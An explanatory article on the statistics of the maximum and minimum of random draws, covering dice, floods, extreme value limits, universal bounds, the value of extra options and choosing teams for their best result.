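# The best and the worst of many random outcomes, and what it is worth to be the one who chooses

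## Maximum, minimum and the person who chooses

The maximum and minimum of several random quantities are the largest and smallest of their values. On average, the maximum is above a typical value and the minimum is below it, and both gaps widen as the number of values grows. This matters to an employer who interviews ten people instead of two, a builder who waits for the slowest supplier, a town at risk from a river's highest flood, and a company that takes the best of fifty answers from an AI model. Having more values helps some of them and hurts others, depending mostly on whether they want high or low values and on who chooses.

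A draw is one realised value of a random variable, such as one candidate, one attempt or one year of river levels. The outcome is best-of-many if the most favourable of several draws counts, and worst-of-many if the least favourable does. The most favourable draw can be the lowest, as it is for a buyer comparing prices. The chooser is the person or process that selects which draw takes effect.

### Two dice

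A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number rolled on a die. Its expectation, $E[X]$, is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Over many repetitions, the average result approaches this value. *Dice* (2024), a University of Colorado course worksheet, gives an expectation of 3.5 for one fair die and 7 for the sum of two.

Suppose you roll two dice and keep only the higher number. There are 36 equally likely pairs. In one of them the higher number is 1, in three it is 2, in five it is 3, and so on up to eleven pairs in which it is 6. The chance that the higher number is $k$ is therefore $(2k-1)/36$, and *Exercise C.3.1*, a worked solution to this problem, gives an expectation of 161/36, or about 4.47. The higher and lower numbers always add up to the total of the two dice, which averages 7, so the lower number averages about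 2.53.

### The distribution of the highest and the lowest draw

Extending this result to any number of draws requires two more definitions. The distribution function of a random variable, $F(x)$, is the probability that its value is at most $x$; for a die, $F(4)$ is 4/6. Two draws are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other. Formally, for any two ranges, the probability that the first draw falls in one and the second in the other is the product of the two separate probabilities.

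The University of Regina's *The Maximum and Minimum of Two IID Random Variables* (2015), a handout whose title abbreviates "independent and identically distributed", starts from two observations. The maximum is at most $x$ exactly when every draw is at most $x$. The minimum is above $x$ exactly when every draw is above $x$. For $n$ draws the first observation leads to

$$P(\max \le x) = P(X_1 \le x, \dots, X_n \le x) = P(X_1 \le x)\cdots P(X_n \le x) = F(x)^n.$$

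The first equality restates the observation, the second uses independence and the third uses the fact that all draws have the same distribution. For the minimum it is easier to work with the chance of exceeding $x$, which is $1-F(x)$ for one draw and $(1-F(x))^n$ for all of them together. Hence

$$P(\min \le x) = 1-(1-F(x))^n.$$

These are cumulative probabilities. When the values are whole numbers, *Minima and Maxima*, a textbook chapter, subtracts neighbouring terms to get the chance of one exact value, so the maximum equals $k$ with probability $F(k)^n - F(k-1)^n$. For two dice this gives $(k^2-(k-1)^2)/36 = (2k-1)/36$, which matches the count above. For continuous quantities, the maximum has density $nF(x)^{n-1}f(x)$, where $f$ is the density of one draw, because one draw sits at $x$, the other $n-1$ lie below it, and any of the $n$ could be the largest.

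The draws need not come from the same distribution. Rey-Bellet (2025), in lecture slides, derives the distribution function of the maximum of two independent variables $X$ and $Y$ as $F_X(x)F_Y(x)$. The maximum of any two variables is at most $x$ exactly when both variables are, so the derivation needs independence only to multiply the two probabilities.

A commuter may care about the minimum or the maximum of the same sample, depending on when she reaches the stop. Tsun, in *Order Statistics*, imagines four buses, any of which would do, that set out for a stop at five o'clock. Their waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of ten minutes, which means that the chance of a bus arriving in the next minute stays the same however long one has already waited. Someone who is at the stop at five cares about the first bus. The chance that one bus has still not come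 after $t$ hours is $e^{-6t}$, so the chance that none of the four has come is $e^{-24t}$, and the average wait for the first is two and a half minutes. Someone whose meeting runs until a quarter past five cares about the last bus instead. Each bus has a 78% chance of having gone by then, so the chance that all four have gone is $0.78^4$, or about 36%.

### Two inequalities that need no independence

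The formulas above require independence, but a weaker and more general result does not. The expected maximum is at least as large as the largest single expectation:

$$E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)] \ge \max(E[X_1],\dots,E[X_n]).$$

The maximum is at least as large as $X_1$ in every outcome, so its expectation is at least $E[X_1]$. The same holds for every other draw, so $E[\max]$ is at least the largest single expectation. The two are equal only if no other draw ever exceeds the one with the largest expectation. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that $E[\min]$ is at most the smallest single expectation.

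Dependence between the dice changes the size of the gap between the average higher and lower numbers but doesn't reverse it. If the second die always copies the first, the two numbers are equal, both average 3.5, and choosing between them gains nothing. If the second die always shows seven minus the first, the higher number is 4, 5 or 6 with equal chance and averages 5, while the lower averages 2. Independent dice fall in between, with averages of 4.47 and 2.53. The formula $F(x)^n$ assumes independence and fails in both dependent cases. When the second die copies the first, for example, the chance that neither number exceeds 3 is one half, but the formula gives one quarter.

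In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the weather determines the value of both options. The chance of rain is 40%. Taking a raincoat is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Someone who must decide the night before should take the coat, which averages 0.8, compared with −1.6 for leaving it. Someone who can look out of the window first takes the coat only when it rains and averages $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.4$. Seeing the weather before choosing is therefore worth $4.4 - 0.8 = 3.6$.

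Wide variation helps someone who keeps only the best of several outcomes. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020), a paper on selecting a group for its expected best result, describes ten members who each have a one in ten chance of scoring 10. The probability that none of them scores 10 is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so the group's expected best score is above 6.5, even if each member scores 0 the rest of the time and averages only 1. Such a group can beat one made up of the people with the highest individual scores. The paper also cites a proof that no rule scoring candidates one at a time can guarantee, in general, more than 8/9 of the best achievable expected maximum.

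### Which end counts, and for whom

The minimum needs no theory of its own, because

$$\min(X_1,\dots,X_n) = -\max(-X_1,\dots,-X_n).$$

The lowest of several prices can be found by changing their signs, taking the largest result and changing its sign back. Prices of 30, 45 and 50 become −30, −45 and −50, the largest of which is −30, so the lowest price is 30. Anything true of the highest value is therefore also true of the lowest cost, once the signs are reversed. A shopper who picks the cheapest of several offers is in the same position as an employer who picks the strongest of several applicants.

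Additional random outcomes can help a person who needs only one success and hurt a person who needs all of them. Eppstein and Lueker's *The Minimum Expectation Selection Problem* describes two people who both want short times. One downloads a file from several servers at once and is done when the first complete copy arrives, so the minimum of the times counts. An additional server can only make the download finish sooner, provided it doesn't slow the others down. The other is a journal editor who sends an article to several referees and waits for all the reports, so the maximum counts, and an additional referee can only delay the finish.

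| Situation | What takes effect | Example | More draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser picks the best value | Maximum of the values | An employer hires the strongest applicant | Help |
| The chooser picks the lowest cost | Minimum of the costs | A shopper takes the cheapest of several equivalent offers | Help |
| Every part has to work | Minimum of the qualities, or maximum of the delays | An editor waits for every referee | Harm |
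| An opponent picks | Minimum of the values to the person on the receiving end | A burglar looks for the weakest window | Harm |

The first two rows are best-of-many and the last two are worst-of-many. In the third row, no one has to choose, because the parts depend on one another in a way that makes the worst one determine the result. An opponent picks the worst outcome deliberately and can also look for more draws.

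### At least one, and all of them

Many questions have only two answers, such as whether a river floods this year. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the maximum of several draws is 1 when at least one of them is a yes, and the minimum is 1 only when they all are. A theorem in notes from William & Mary, a university in Virginia, covers independent draws with unequal chances $p_1,\dots,p_n$: at least one yes has probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. If every draw has the same chance $p$, then

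$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all } n) = p^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, a hundred draws have a 63% chance of containing at least one yes. Multiplying 100 by 1% gives the expected number of yeses, which is one. Some sets of a hundred draws contain more than one yes, and 37% contain none. Reaching a probability $c$ of at least one yes takes $\ln(1-c)/\ln(1-p)$ draws, rounded up. At 1% per draw, that is 69 draws for an even chance and 459 for a 99% chance.

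The term "100-year flood" is often misunderstood. *100-Year flood*, a US Geological Survey poster (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010), explains that it refers to a water level that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing in any one year. Such floods can therefore occur less than a century apart. The chance of at least one during a thirty-year mortgage is 26%. The chance of two within fifteen years is only about 1% for a given river, but across many rivers it is likely to happen somewhere.

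The formula for all $n$ gives the chance that every part of a machine works. A machine with a hundred essential parts, each 99% reliable, runs only 37% of the time. For the whole machine to be 99% reliable, each part may fail only about once in ten thousand times. Both calculations assume independent draws. If wet years come in runs, or the parts come from the same faulty batch, the failures bunch together and the true figures differ.

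### When another option cannot hurt

Suppose a chooser already has one option and somebody offers a second. The offer cannot leave the chooser worse off if four conditions hold:

- the chooser sees the true value of both options before picking;
- looking at them costs nothing;
- the chooser may refuse the new option and carry on exactly as before;
- nobody else behaves differently because the option exists.

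Under these conditions the chooser gets the larger of the two values, which is always at least the first. This holds in every outcome, whether or not the options depend on each other. Stanford's tutorial slide *Value-of-Information* likewise states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, and that it is worth nothing if it would not change the decision. Similarly, a second option adds nothing if it never beats the first.

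The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A chooser who cannot see the true values but knows the probabilities can still pick the option with the higher expectation, so an extra option does not lower the average result, though a particular pick may turn out badly. Mistaken estimates are more dangerous, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each is right on average. An extra option can also lower the average result if the chooser has to give up too much to see it. The second die raises the expected score from 3.5 to 4.47, so a player who gives up a full point to see it loses about 0.03 points on average.

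The other two conditions are easier to overlook. J. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* discusses both, drawing on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and a paper by Gerald Dworkin about whether more choice is better than less. A dinner invitation can leave a guest worse off even though the guest can decline. Before the invitation, the guest was absent by default. Afterwards, the guest can be absent only by refusing, which is a different outcome and may be a worse one. Asking first whether the person would like an invitation usually doesn't help, because that question creates the same awkwardness.

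Velleman's own subject is euthanasia. He argues that a recognised right to it would harm some patients who never misjudge their own interests, because others could then ask them to justify staying alive. That conclusion depends on how families and institutions would behave, which we cannot learn from the dinner example. The logical point that a new option can change the value of an existing one does not depend on their behaviour.

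Other people's reactions can do the same. In Schelling's example, a union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut has a strong bargaining position. If the members let the leader accept one, management may hold out for it, and the leader then has to choose between a pay cut and a strike when a better deal might have been available. Dworkin's example is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe. The cashier would know exactly when to open it, but a robber would have a reason to threaten a cashier who could.

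*How often does taking away options help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simulation to estimate how common such cases are. The simulation generated small two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1 and computed their Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. It then deleted one of the first player's options and solved each game again. The deletion improved the first player's payoff usually in less than a third of games, most often when both players had many options, and improved the other player's in about half. These shares are based on treating all equilibria of a game as equally likely, and, as one commenter objected, they probably depend heavily on which games people face. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how often a real negotiator should want fewer options, but it suggests that the union leader's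 predicament is not just a curiosity.

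## How far the best and the worst move as draws are added

How far the highest of many draws lies above the average depends on the distribution's tail, the part far from its centre. Taking ten times as many draws may hardly change the expected maximum, raise it by a roughly fixed amount or triple it. The four distributions below cover these cases, all with independent draws.

- The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 makes every value in that range equally likely.
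- The exponential distribution with mean 1, often used for waiting times, exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$.
- The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures spread: it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The Pareto distribution with exponent 2 never falls below 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-2}$. It has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are comparatively common. A value above 10 turns up once in a hundred draws, whereas an exponential draw exceeds 10 about once in 22,000.

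| Distribution | Expected value of | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Maximum | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Exponential | Maximum | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| | Minimum | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Normal | Maximum | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| | Minimum | 0 | −1.54 | −2.51 | −3.24 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | Maximum | 2 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 |
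| | Minimum | 2 | 1.05 | 1.005 | 1.0005 |

When $n$ points are drawn uniformly at random on a line of length 1, they cut it into $n+1$ gaps, each with average length $1/(n+1)$. The lowest point is one gap from the left end and the highest is $n$ gaps from it, so the expected minimum is $1/(n+1)$ and the expected maximum is $n/(n+1)$. With 100 draws the expected maximum is about 0.99, so further draws can raise it by only about 0.01.

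The normal distribution has no upper limit, but its expected maximum rises very slowly. No simple formula gives the exact values for every $n$, though a short argument gives an upper bound. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{tE[\max]} \le E\left[e^{t\max}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left[e^{tX_i}\right] = n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The second holds because $e^{t\max}$ is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. The last step is a standard formula for the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[\max] \le \ln n/t + t/2$, and the choice $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

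$$E[\max] \le \sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The bound is 2.15 for ten draws, 3.03 for a hundred and 3.72 for a thousand, somewhat above the true values at these sizes. Even for a million draws, the expected maximum is no more than 5.26 standard deviations. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015), a paper on how many candidates to inspect before choosing one, gives the growth rate as $2\sqrt{\ln n}$. This is $\sqrt 2$ times the bound and seems to be a slip, but the paper's computed values, such as 1.54 for ten draws and 2.38 for seventy, are right.

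For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the maximum of $n$ draws is roughly the level that one draw in $n$ exceeds. Setting $x^{-2} = 1/n$ gives $x = \sqrt n$, so a hundredfold increase in draws makes the maximum about ten times as large. Skufca and ben-Avraham note that for a general exponent $\alpha$, the maximum grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the exact average of the maximum from its density; for exponent 2, this average is about $\sqrt{\pi n}$ when $n$ is large. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, even a single draw has an infinite expectation.

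The mean is a poor guide to a typical result when the tail is this heavy. The highest of a hundred Pareto draws has a mean of 17.7 but a median of 12.0, because a few enormous values pull the mean up. For the highest of a hundred normal draws, the mean and median are nearly equal, at 2.51 and 2.46.

In all four cases each further draw adds less than the one before. The $n$th draw raises the maximum past a level $x$ only if all the earlier draws were at or below $x$ and the new one is above it. Adding up over all levels, the expected gain from the $n$th draw is

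$$\int F(x)^{n-1}\,(1-F(x))\,dx,$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows, because $F(x)$ is at most 1. This is true of heavy tails as well, although the gains shrink much more slowly there. For any symmetric distribution, Skufca and ben-Avraham prove that three draws gain exactly one and a half times as much over the mean as two draws do. One way to see it is to take three draws and list the higher value of each of the three possible pairs. The highest draw appears twice in the list and the middle one once. The middle draw averages the mean, so three times the gain from two draws must equal twice the gain from three.

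### The exponential case, step by step

If $n$ light bulbs with independent exponential lifetimes that average 1 are switched on together, the last bulb to fail has the maximum lifetime. The average maximum is the average wait until the first failure plus the average waits between successive failures.

The chance that all $n$ are still burning at time $x$ is $e^{-nx}$, as with the first of the four buses, so the expected minimum, the average time to the first failure, is $1/n$.

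At that moment $n-1$ bulbs are still burning. Time already passed makes no difference to an exponential lifetime, since $e^{-(s+x)}/e^{-s} = e^{-x}$. (Real bulbs wear out, so this is an idealisation.) The remaining bulbs are in effect $n-1$ new ones, and the average wait for the next failure is $1/(n-1)$. The wait after that averages $1/(n-2)$, and so on until one bulb is left, which burns for a further 1 on average. Hence

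$$E[\max] = \frac1n + \frac1{n-1} + \dots + \frac12 + 1 = H_n \approx \ln n + 0.577.$$

The sum $H_n$ is the $n$th harmonic number. Multiplying the number of bulbs by ten adds about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the life of the longest-lasting bulb, whatever the starting number.

Most of the time passes while only a few bulbs are burning. With a hundred bulbs, the first fifty failures take about 0.69 mean lifetimes on average, while the last ten take 2.93 of the total of 5.19. The same sum gives an average wait for the last of the four buses of $10 \times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)$, or nearly 21 minutes.

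### Costs that have a floor and no ceiling

Suppose the exponential variable is the cost of a job, with an average of 1 million. A client who can take the cheapest of a hundred independent offers pays 0.01 million on average, which saves 0.99 million. More offers could never bring the saving above 1 million, because a cost cannot fall below zero. Someone who has to take the most expensive of the hundred pays 5.19 million on average, which is 4.19 million more than the average cost, and this excess keeps growing with each additional offer.

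Any difference between how far the best and the worst move comes from the shape of the distribution. In a symmetric distribution, such as the normal or the uniform, the maximum and the minimum are on average equally far from the mean. If a cost has a floor and a long upper tail, the best case can't fall below the floor, but the worst case has no limit. The Pareto distribution is even more lopsided. Going from one draw to a hundred lowers its average minimum from 2 to about 1 and raises its average maximum from 2 to nearly 18.

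Papadatos (2018), in *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables*, proves that the expected maximum of independent non-negative draws is at most the sum of their means. With $n$ draws of mean $\mu$, the expected worst cost is therefore at most $n\mu$, while the expected best cost is between 0 and $\mu$. The expected worst cost approaches $n\mu$ when each cost is nearly always zero and very occasionally huge. Two of the $n$ costs are then rarely huge at once, so the maximum nearly equals the total.

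Choosing the lowest cost can also make the expected cost finite when the expectation of each individual cost is infinite. Suppose a cost exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-0.8}$ for every $x$ above 1, so that its expectation is infinite. The cheaper of two such independent costs exceeds $x$ only if both do, which has probability $x^{-1.6}$, and its expectation is about 2.7. Papadatos has a more general result. If $n$ independent non-negative draws have finite means, then the $n$th power of their minimum also has a finite mean. A second offer can thus be worth a great deal to someone who may refuse the first, even if both offers have the same distribution.

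Swapping gains and losses reverses these conclusions. A lender gets back at most what the borrower owes and may lose all of it. Picking the best of many sound loans therefore gains the lender little, but being stuck with the worst one can cost nearly the whole sum.

### The three limiting distributions

The examples so far concern averages, but extreme value theory describes the whole distribution of the maximum when $n$ is large. *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) traces the subject to a 1928 paper by Fisher and Tippett, who found that only three kinds of limit are possible. Their result concerns the maximum $M_n$ of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If there are numbers $a_n$ and $b_n > 0$ such that the distribution of $(M_n - a_n)/b_n$ converges, as $n$ grows, to a limit that is not concentrated at a single point, then that limit must be one of the following, up to a change of location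 and scale.

| Upper tail of one draw | Limit | Probability of a value at most z |
|---|---|---|
| Falls like a power, $x^{-\alpha}$ | Fréchet | $\exp(-z^{-\alpha})$ for $z>0$ |
| Falls faster than any power, with no upper end | Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-z})$ |
| Stops at an upper end and falls like a power of the distance to it, with exponent $\beta$ | Weibull | $\exp(-(-z)^{\beta})$ for $z<0$ |

Three of the four distributions above lead to one limit each, and the calculation is nearly the same every time. It uses the formula $F(x)^n$ for the maximum and the fact that $(1-c/n)^n$ approaches $e^{-c}$. For the exponential,

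$$P(M_n - \ln n \le z) = \left(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{n}\right)^n \to \exp(-e^{-z}).$$

For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that $M_n/\sqrt n$ is at most $z$ equals $(1 - z^{-2}/n)^n$, which approaches $\exp(-z^{-2})$, a Fréchet distribution. For the uniform distribution, the chance that $n(M_n-1)$ is at most a negative number $z$ equals $(1+z/n)^n$, which approaches $e^z$, the Weibull distribution with $\beta = 1$.

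Intuitively, so few shapes can occur because the maximum of $2n$ draws is the larger of the maxima of two batches of $n$. If the limit has a fixed shape, the larger of two draws from it must therefore have the same shape, apart from a shift or stretch. The three limits have this property, and *Extremes and Records* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives the exact changes: taking the maximum of $n$ draws shifts a Gumbel distribution up by $\ln n$, stretches a Fréchet distribution by a factor of $n^{1/\alpha}$ and squeezes a Weibull distribution towards its upper end by a factor of $n^{1/\beta}$.

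Distributions in the same class can have maxima that grow at very different rates. According to *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks*, the normal, exponential, gamma and lognormal distributions all lead to a Gumbel limit. The highest of a thousand standard normal draws has a median of 3.2, but for the corresponding lognormal draws, whose logarithms are normal, the median is $e^{3.2}$, or about 24. Knowing that the limit is Gumbel is therefore not enough to predict how large the maximum will be. A distribution with a finite upper end can also have a Gumbel limit instead of a Weibull one. According to *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), this happens when the density vanishes faster than any power on the way to the upper end.

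The two ends of one distribution can belong to different classes, because each limit depends only on the tail at that end. The maximum of exponential draws has a Gumbel limit. The minimum, like a cost, cannot fall below zero, and it has a Weibull limit after the sign change that turns minima into maxima.

The theorem concerns the limit and gives no rule for how large $n$ must be for a good approximation. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* calls the convergence "extremely slow" and reports that simulations and experiments rarely show the limiting distributions clearly. The approximation is worst for the rarest values. The chance that the highest of a thousand normal draws exceeds 5 is about 3 in 10,000, but the Gumbel approximation with the usual textbook shift and scale gives about 9 in 10,000. Someone who used it to set a safety margin would overestimate this risk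 by a factor of three, even though it puts the average maximum at 3.27, close to the true 3.24.

*Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* notes that some distributions have no limit of this kind. One example is the number of coin tosses needed to get a head, because its maximum can only move in whole steps. The maximum of repeated die rolls soon reaches 6 and stays there, which is the single-point case that the theorem excludes.

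A modest number of observations is rarely enough to tell which class applies. A few decades of rainfall records can look like a Gumbel case when the true tail is heavier, and the fitted curve then understates the largest storms. Extrapolating from observed extremes to rarer ones requires an assumption about the tail, as does estimating how often an AI model will fail over many more uses than its developers tested.

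### Bounds that hold for any distribution

When the distribution is unknown but its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are known, there is still a limit to how high the expected maximum can be. Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, derived it in neighbouring papers in the same issue of a journal. For $n$ independent draws from one distribution, it is

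$$E[\max] \le \mu + \sigma\,\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2n-1}}.$$

The proof is short. Let $Q(u)$ be the value that a draw stays below with probability $u$, so that $Q(0.5)$ is the median. A random draw has the same distribution as $Q(U)$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ uniform draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$E[\max]-\mu = \int_0^1 (Q(u)-\mu)\,(nu^{n-1}-1)\,du.$$

Subtracting 1 in the second bracket does not change the integral, because $Q(u)-\mu$ averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most the product of the root-mean-squares of the two factors, which are $\sigma$ for the first and $(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$ for the second.

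Equality requires the two factors to be proportional, so the distribution that reaches the bound is different for every $n$. For two draws it is the uniform distribution. The bound grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$, but the expected maximum eventually grows more slowly than this for any single distribution with a finite standard deviation. The Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has an infinite standard deviation, so the bound places no limit on its expected maximum.

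Gumbel also describes an earlier result by Moriguti for symmetric distributions, for which the largest possible gain is smaller. For ten draws the limit is 1.62 standard deviations. The normal distribution comes close to the limit at ten draws, with a gain of 1.54, but is far below it at a thousand.

| Expected maximum above the mean, in standard deviations | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
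| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 |
| Upper bound, symmetric and independent | 1.62 | 5.01 | 15.8 |
| Upper bound, independent | 2.06 | 7.02 | 22.3 |
| Upper bound, any dependence | 3.00 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

The bottom row does not assume independence. It follows from an inequality by Arnold and Groeneveld that Papadatos (2014), in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, sets out, and for draws with equal means and standard deviations it reads

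$$E[\max] \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{n-1}.$$

A lottery with exactly one winning ticket reaches this bound. If one of ten tickets, picked at random, is worth 3 and the other nine are worth −1/3 each, then every ticket has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a chooser who can see the values gets 3 every time. If the tickets were independent, there would sometimes be no winner and sometimes more than one, of which the chooser could use only one.

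If the full distribution of each draw is known, dependence can raise the maximum by much less. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws exceeds $x$ is at most $n(1-F(x))$, whatever the dependence. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) starts from this bound and concludes that the upper bounds on the maximum for dependent and independent draws differ little. For exponential draws, the expected maximum is at most $1+\ln n$ under any dependence, compared with about $0.577+\ln n$ under independence. With a hundred draws, these values are 5.61 and 5.19. Dependence can lower the maximum by much more than it can raise it, as with the die that copies the other.

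### Who gains from variance

For two draws, an identity shows what variation is worth to each side:

$$\max(X,Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} + \frac{|X-Y|}{2}, \qquad \min(X,Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} - \frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

Compared with the average of two draws, someone who chooses the higher value gains half the distance between them, and someone left with the lower value loses the same amount. Spreading the draws out without changing their means increases this gain and loss on average, while the expected average of the two draws stays the same.

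Adding independent noise that averages zero to each draw cannot lower the expected maximum, however many draws there are. A chooser could ignore it and keep the draw that was highest before the noise was added, which would give the same average result as before. Taking the highest noisy value always gives at least as much. By the same argument with signs reversed, the noise cannot raise the expected minimum.

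A distribution with a lower mean can have a higher expected maximum if it varies more. If $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, then $n$ normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 have an expected maximum of $2\kappa_n$, while $n$ normal draws with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 have an expected maximum of $1+\kappa_n$. The first is larger when $\kappa_n$ exceeds 1, which takes at least four draws, since $\kappa_3$ is 0.85 and $\kappa_4$ is 1.03.

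| | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.06 | 3.08 | 5.02 |
| Expected maximum, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.54 | 3.51 |
| Expected minimum, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0 | −1.69 | −2.06 | −3.08 | −5.02 |
| Expected minimum, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.54 | −1.51 |

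The exposed person should prefer the second kind at every $n$, and more strongly as $n$ grows. A chooser and an exposed person can therefore have opposite preferences even when they agree on every probability.

But the standard deviation alone does not guarantee a gain. A draw that is 100 or −100 with a chance of 1 in 20,000 each, and otherwise 0, has a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standard normal draw. Yet the highest of ten such draws averages only about 0.05, because all ten are usually 0. Such rare, extreme values become valuable to a chooser only when there are enough draws to make a 100 likely. Hartley and David could give lower bounds for the expected range, the distance between the highest and the lowest draw, only by assuming that the values stay within fixed limits.

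In *Leading the Field*, Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) consider independent contestants whose results vary symmetrically around the same mean, some more widely than others. Between any two of them, each wins half the time. With three or more, the most variable contestant is the most likely to come first and also the most likely to come last, because a very variable result tends to be above or below all the others, while a steady one more often lands in the middle.

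Their main illustration is the ranking of schools by average test score. The standard deviation of a school's average falls as one over the square root of its number of pupils. Suppose three schools draw pupils from the same population and one has a quarter as many as each of the other two, so its average has twice the standard deviation. By their formula for three normal contestants, the small school has a 40% chance of the highest average and each large school has a 30% chance. The chances of the lowest average are the same. Lists of the top and bottom schools will therefore both contain many small ones, even if size makes no difference to teaching.

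### Choosing a team for its best result

In the earlier example from *Hitting the High Notes*, an erratic team beat a steady one. This raises the question of how an organiser who needs only one good solution can recognise useful candidates when they can only be tested individually. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) studied this question in *Team Performance with Test Scores* for independent candidates with non-negative scores.

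Picking the $k$ candidates with the highest averages can give a team whose expected best score is lower than that of the best team by a factor of $k$. Suppose ten steady candidates always score 1.01, and ten others score 1,000 with a chance of one in a thousand and otherwise 0. The steady candidates have slightly higher averages, so they are picked for a team of ten, and their best score is 1.01. The other ten would have an expected best score of nearly 10.

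A better test measures what Kleinberg and Raghu call potential, which is the average value of a candidate's best result in $k$ independent attempts. In the example, a steady candidate still gets 1.01 on this test, and an erratic one gets nearly 10. A team made up of the top scorers is always within a constant factor of the best possible team, whatever its size. The constant they prove is just under 30, so the guarantee is weak in practice, but it matters because the constant does not grow with $k$. A related test, the average of a candidate's results in the top $1/k$ of cases, has a constant of about 16.

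If the team's performance is the sum of its $h$ best results, the candidate gets $k/h$ attempts in the test instead of $k$. When every member's result counts, $h$ equals $k$, so the candidate gets one attempt and the test reduces to the average. How much weight a selector should put on potential therefore depends on how many results the team will use.

Kleinberg and Raghu proved the earlier limit of 8/9 on what any test of single candidates can guarantee, and their proof uses only a few candidates. Ann scores 2 half the time and otherwise 0, Ben always scores 1, and Cal scores 4/3 half the time and otherwise 0. Ben is the better partner for Ann, because the expected best score is 3/2 for Ann and Ben but only 4/3 for Ann and Cal. If Ann is replaced by a second candidate who always scores 1, Cal becomes the better partner, with an expected best score of 7/6 against 1 with Ben. Ben's certain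 1 helps when his partner might score 0, but adds nothing when his partner always scores 1 too. A test that looks at Ben and Cal in isolation has to rank them the same way in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Selectors who know each candidate's distribution can take such interactions into account. The expected maximum has diminishing returns, so a new member adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one contained in it. Kleinberg and Raghu point out that it therefore works fairly well to build the team one candidate at a time, always adding the one who raises the expected maximum most. A general theorem guarantees that this procedure achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible expected maximum. *Hitting the High Notes* gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best team as one likes in a reasonable running time, although finding the exact optimum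 is computationally hard in general.

The same paper proposes a simpler score for tails that are not heavy. It ranks candidates by the level each exceeds with probability $1/\sqrt k$, or one time in five for a team of 25. The guarantee covers the uniform, exponential and normal distributions but not the Pareto. In a trial on predicting which tweets would become popular, this score and the potential test performed about equally well, and both did better than ordinary regression, which predicts averages, over a wide range of settings.

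## What the power to choose is worth when choice is limited

In most of the calculations so far, the chooser saw every draw for free and could take the best. In practice, interviews and prototypes cost money, a refused offer may not come back, and there may be time to look at only two or three options. All of these limits lower the value of choosing, some far more than others.

### Paying for each draw

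Suppose that draws are uniform between 0 and 1 and that looking at one costs 0.01. If the chooser has to fix the number of draws in advance, a batch of $n$ nets $n/(n+1) - 0.01n$ on average. The $n$th draw raises the expected maximum by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{1}{n(n+1)},$$

so it is worth its price as long as $n(n+1)$ is at most 100. This holds for nine draws (90) but not for ten (110). The best batch is therefore nine, which nets $0.9 - 0.09 = 0.81$.

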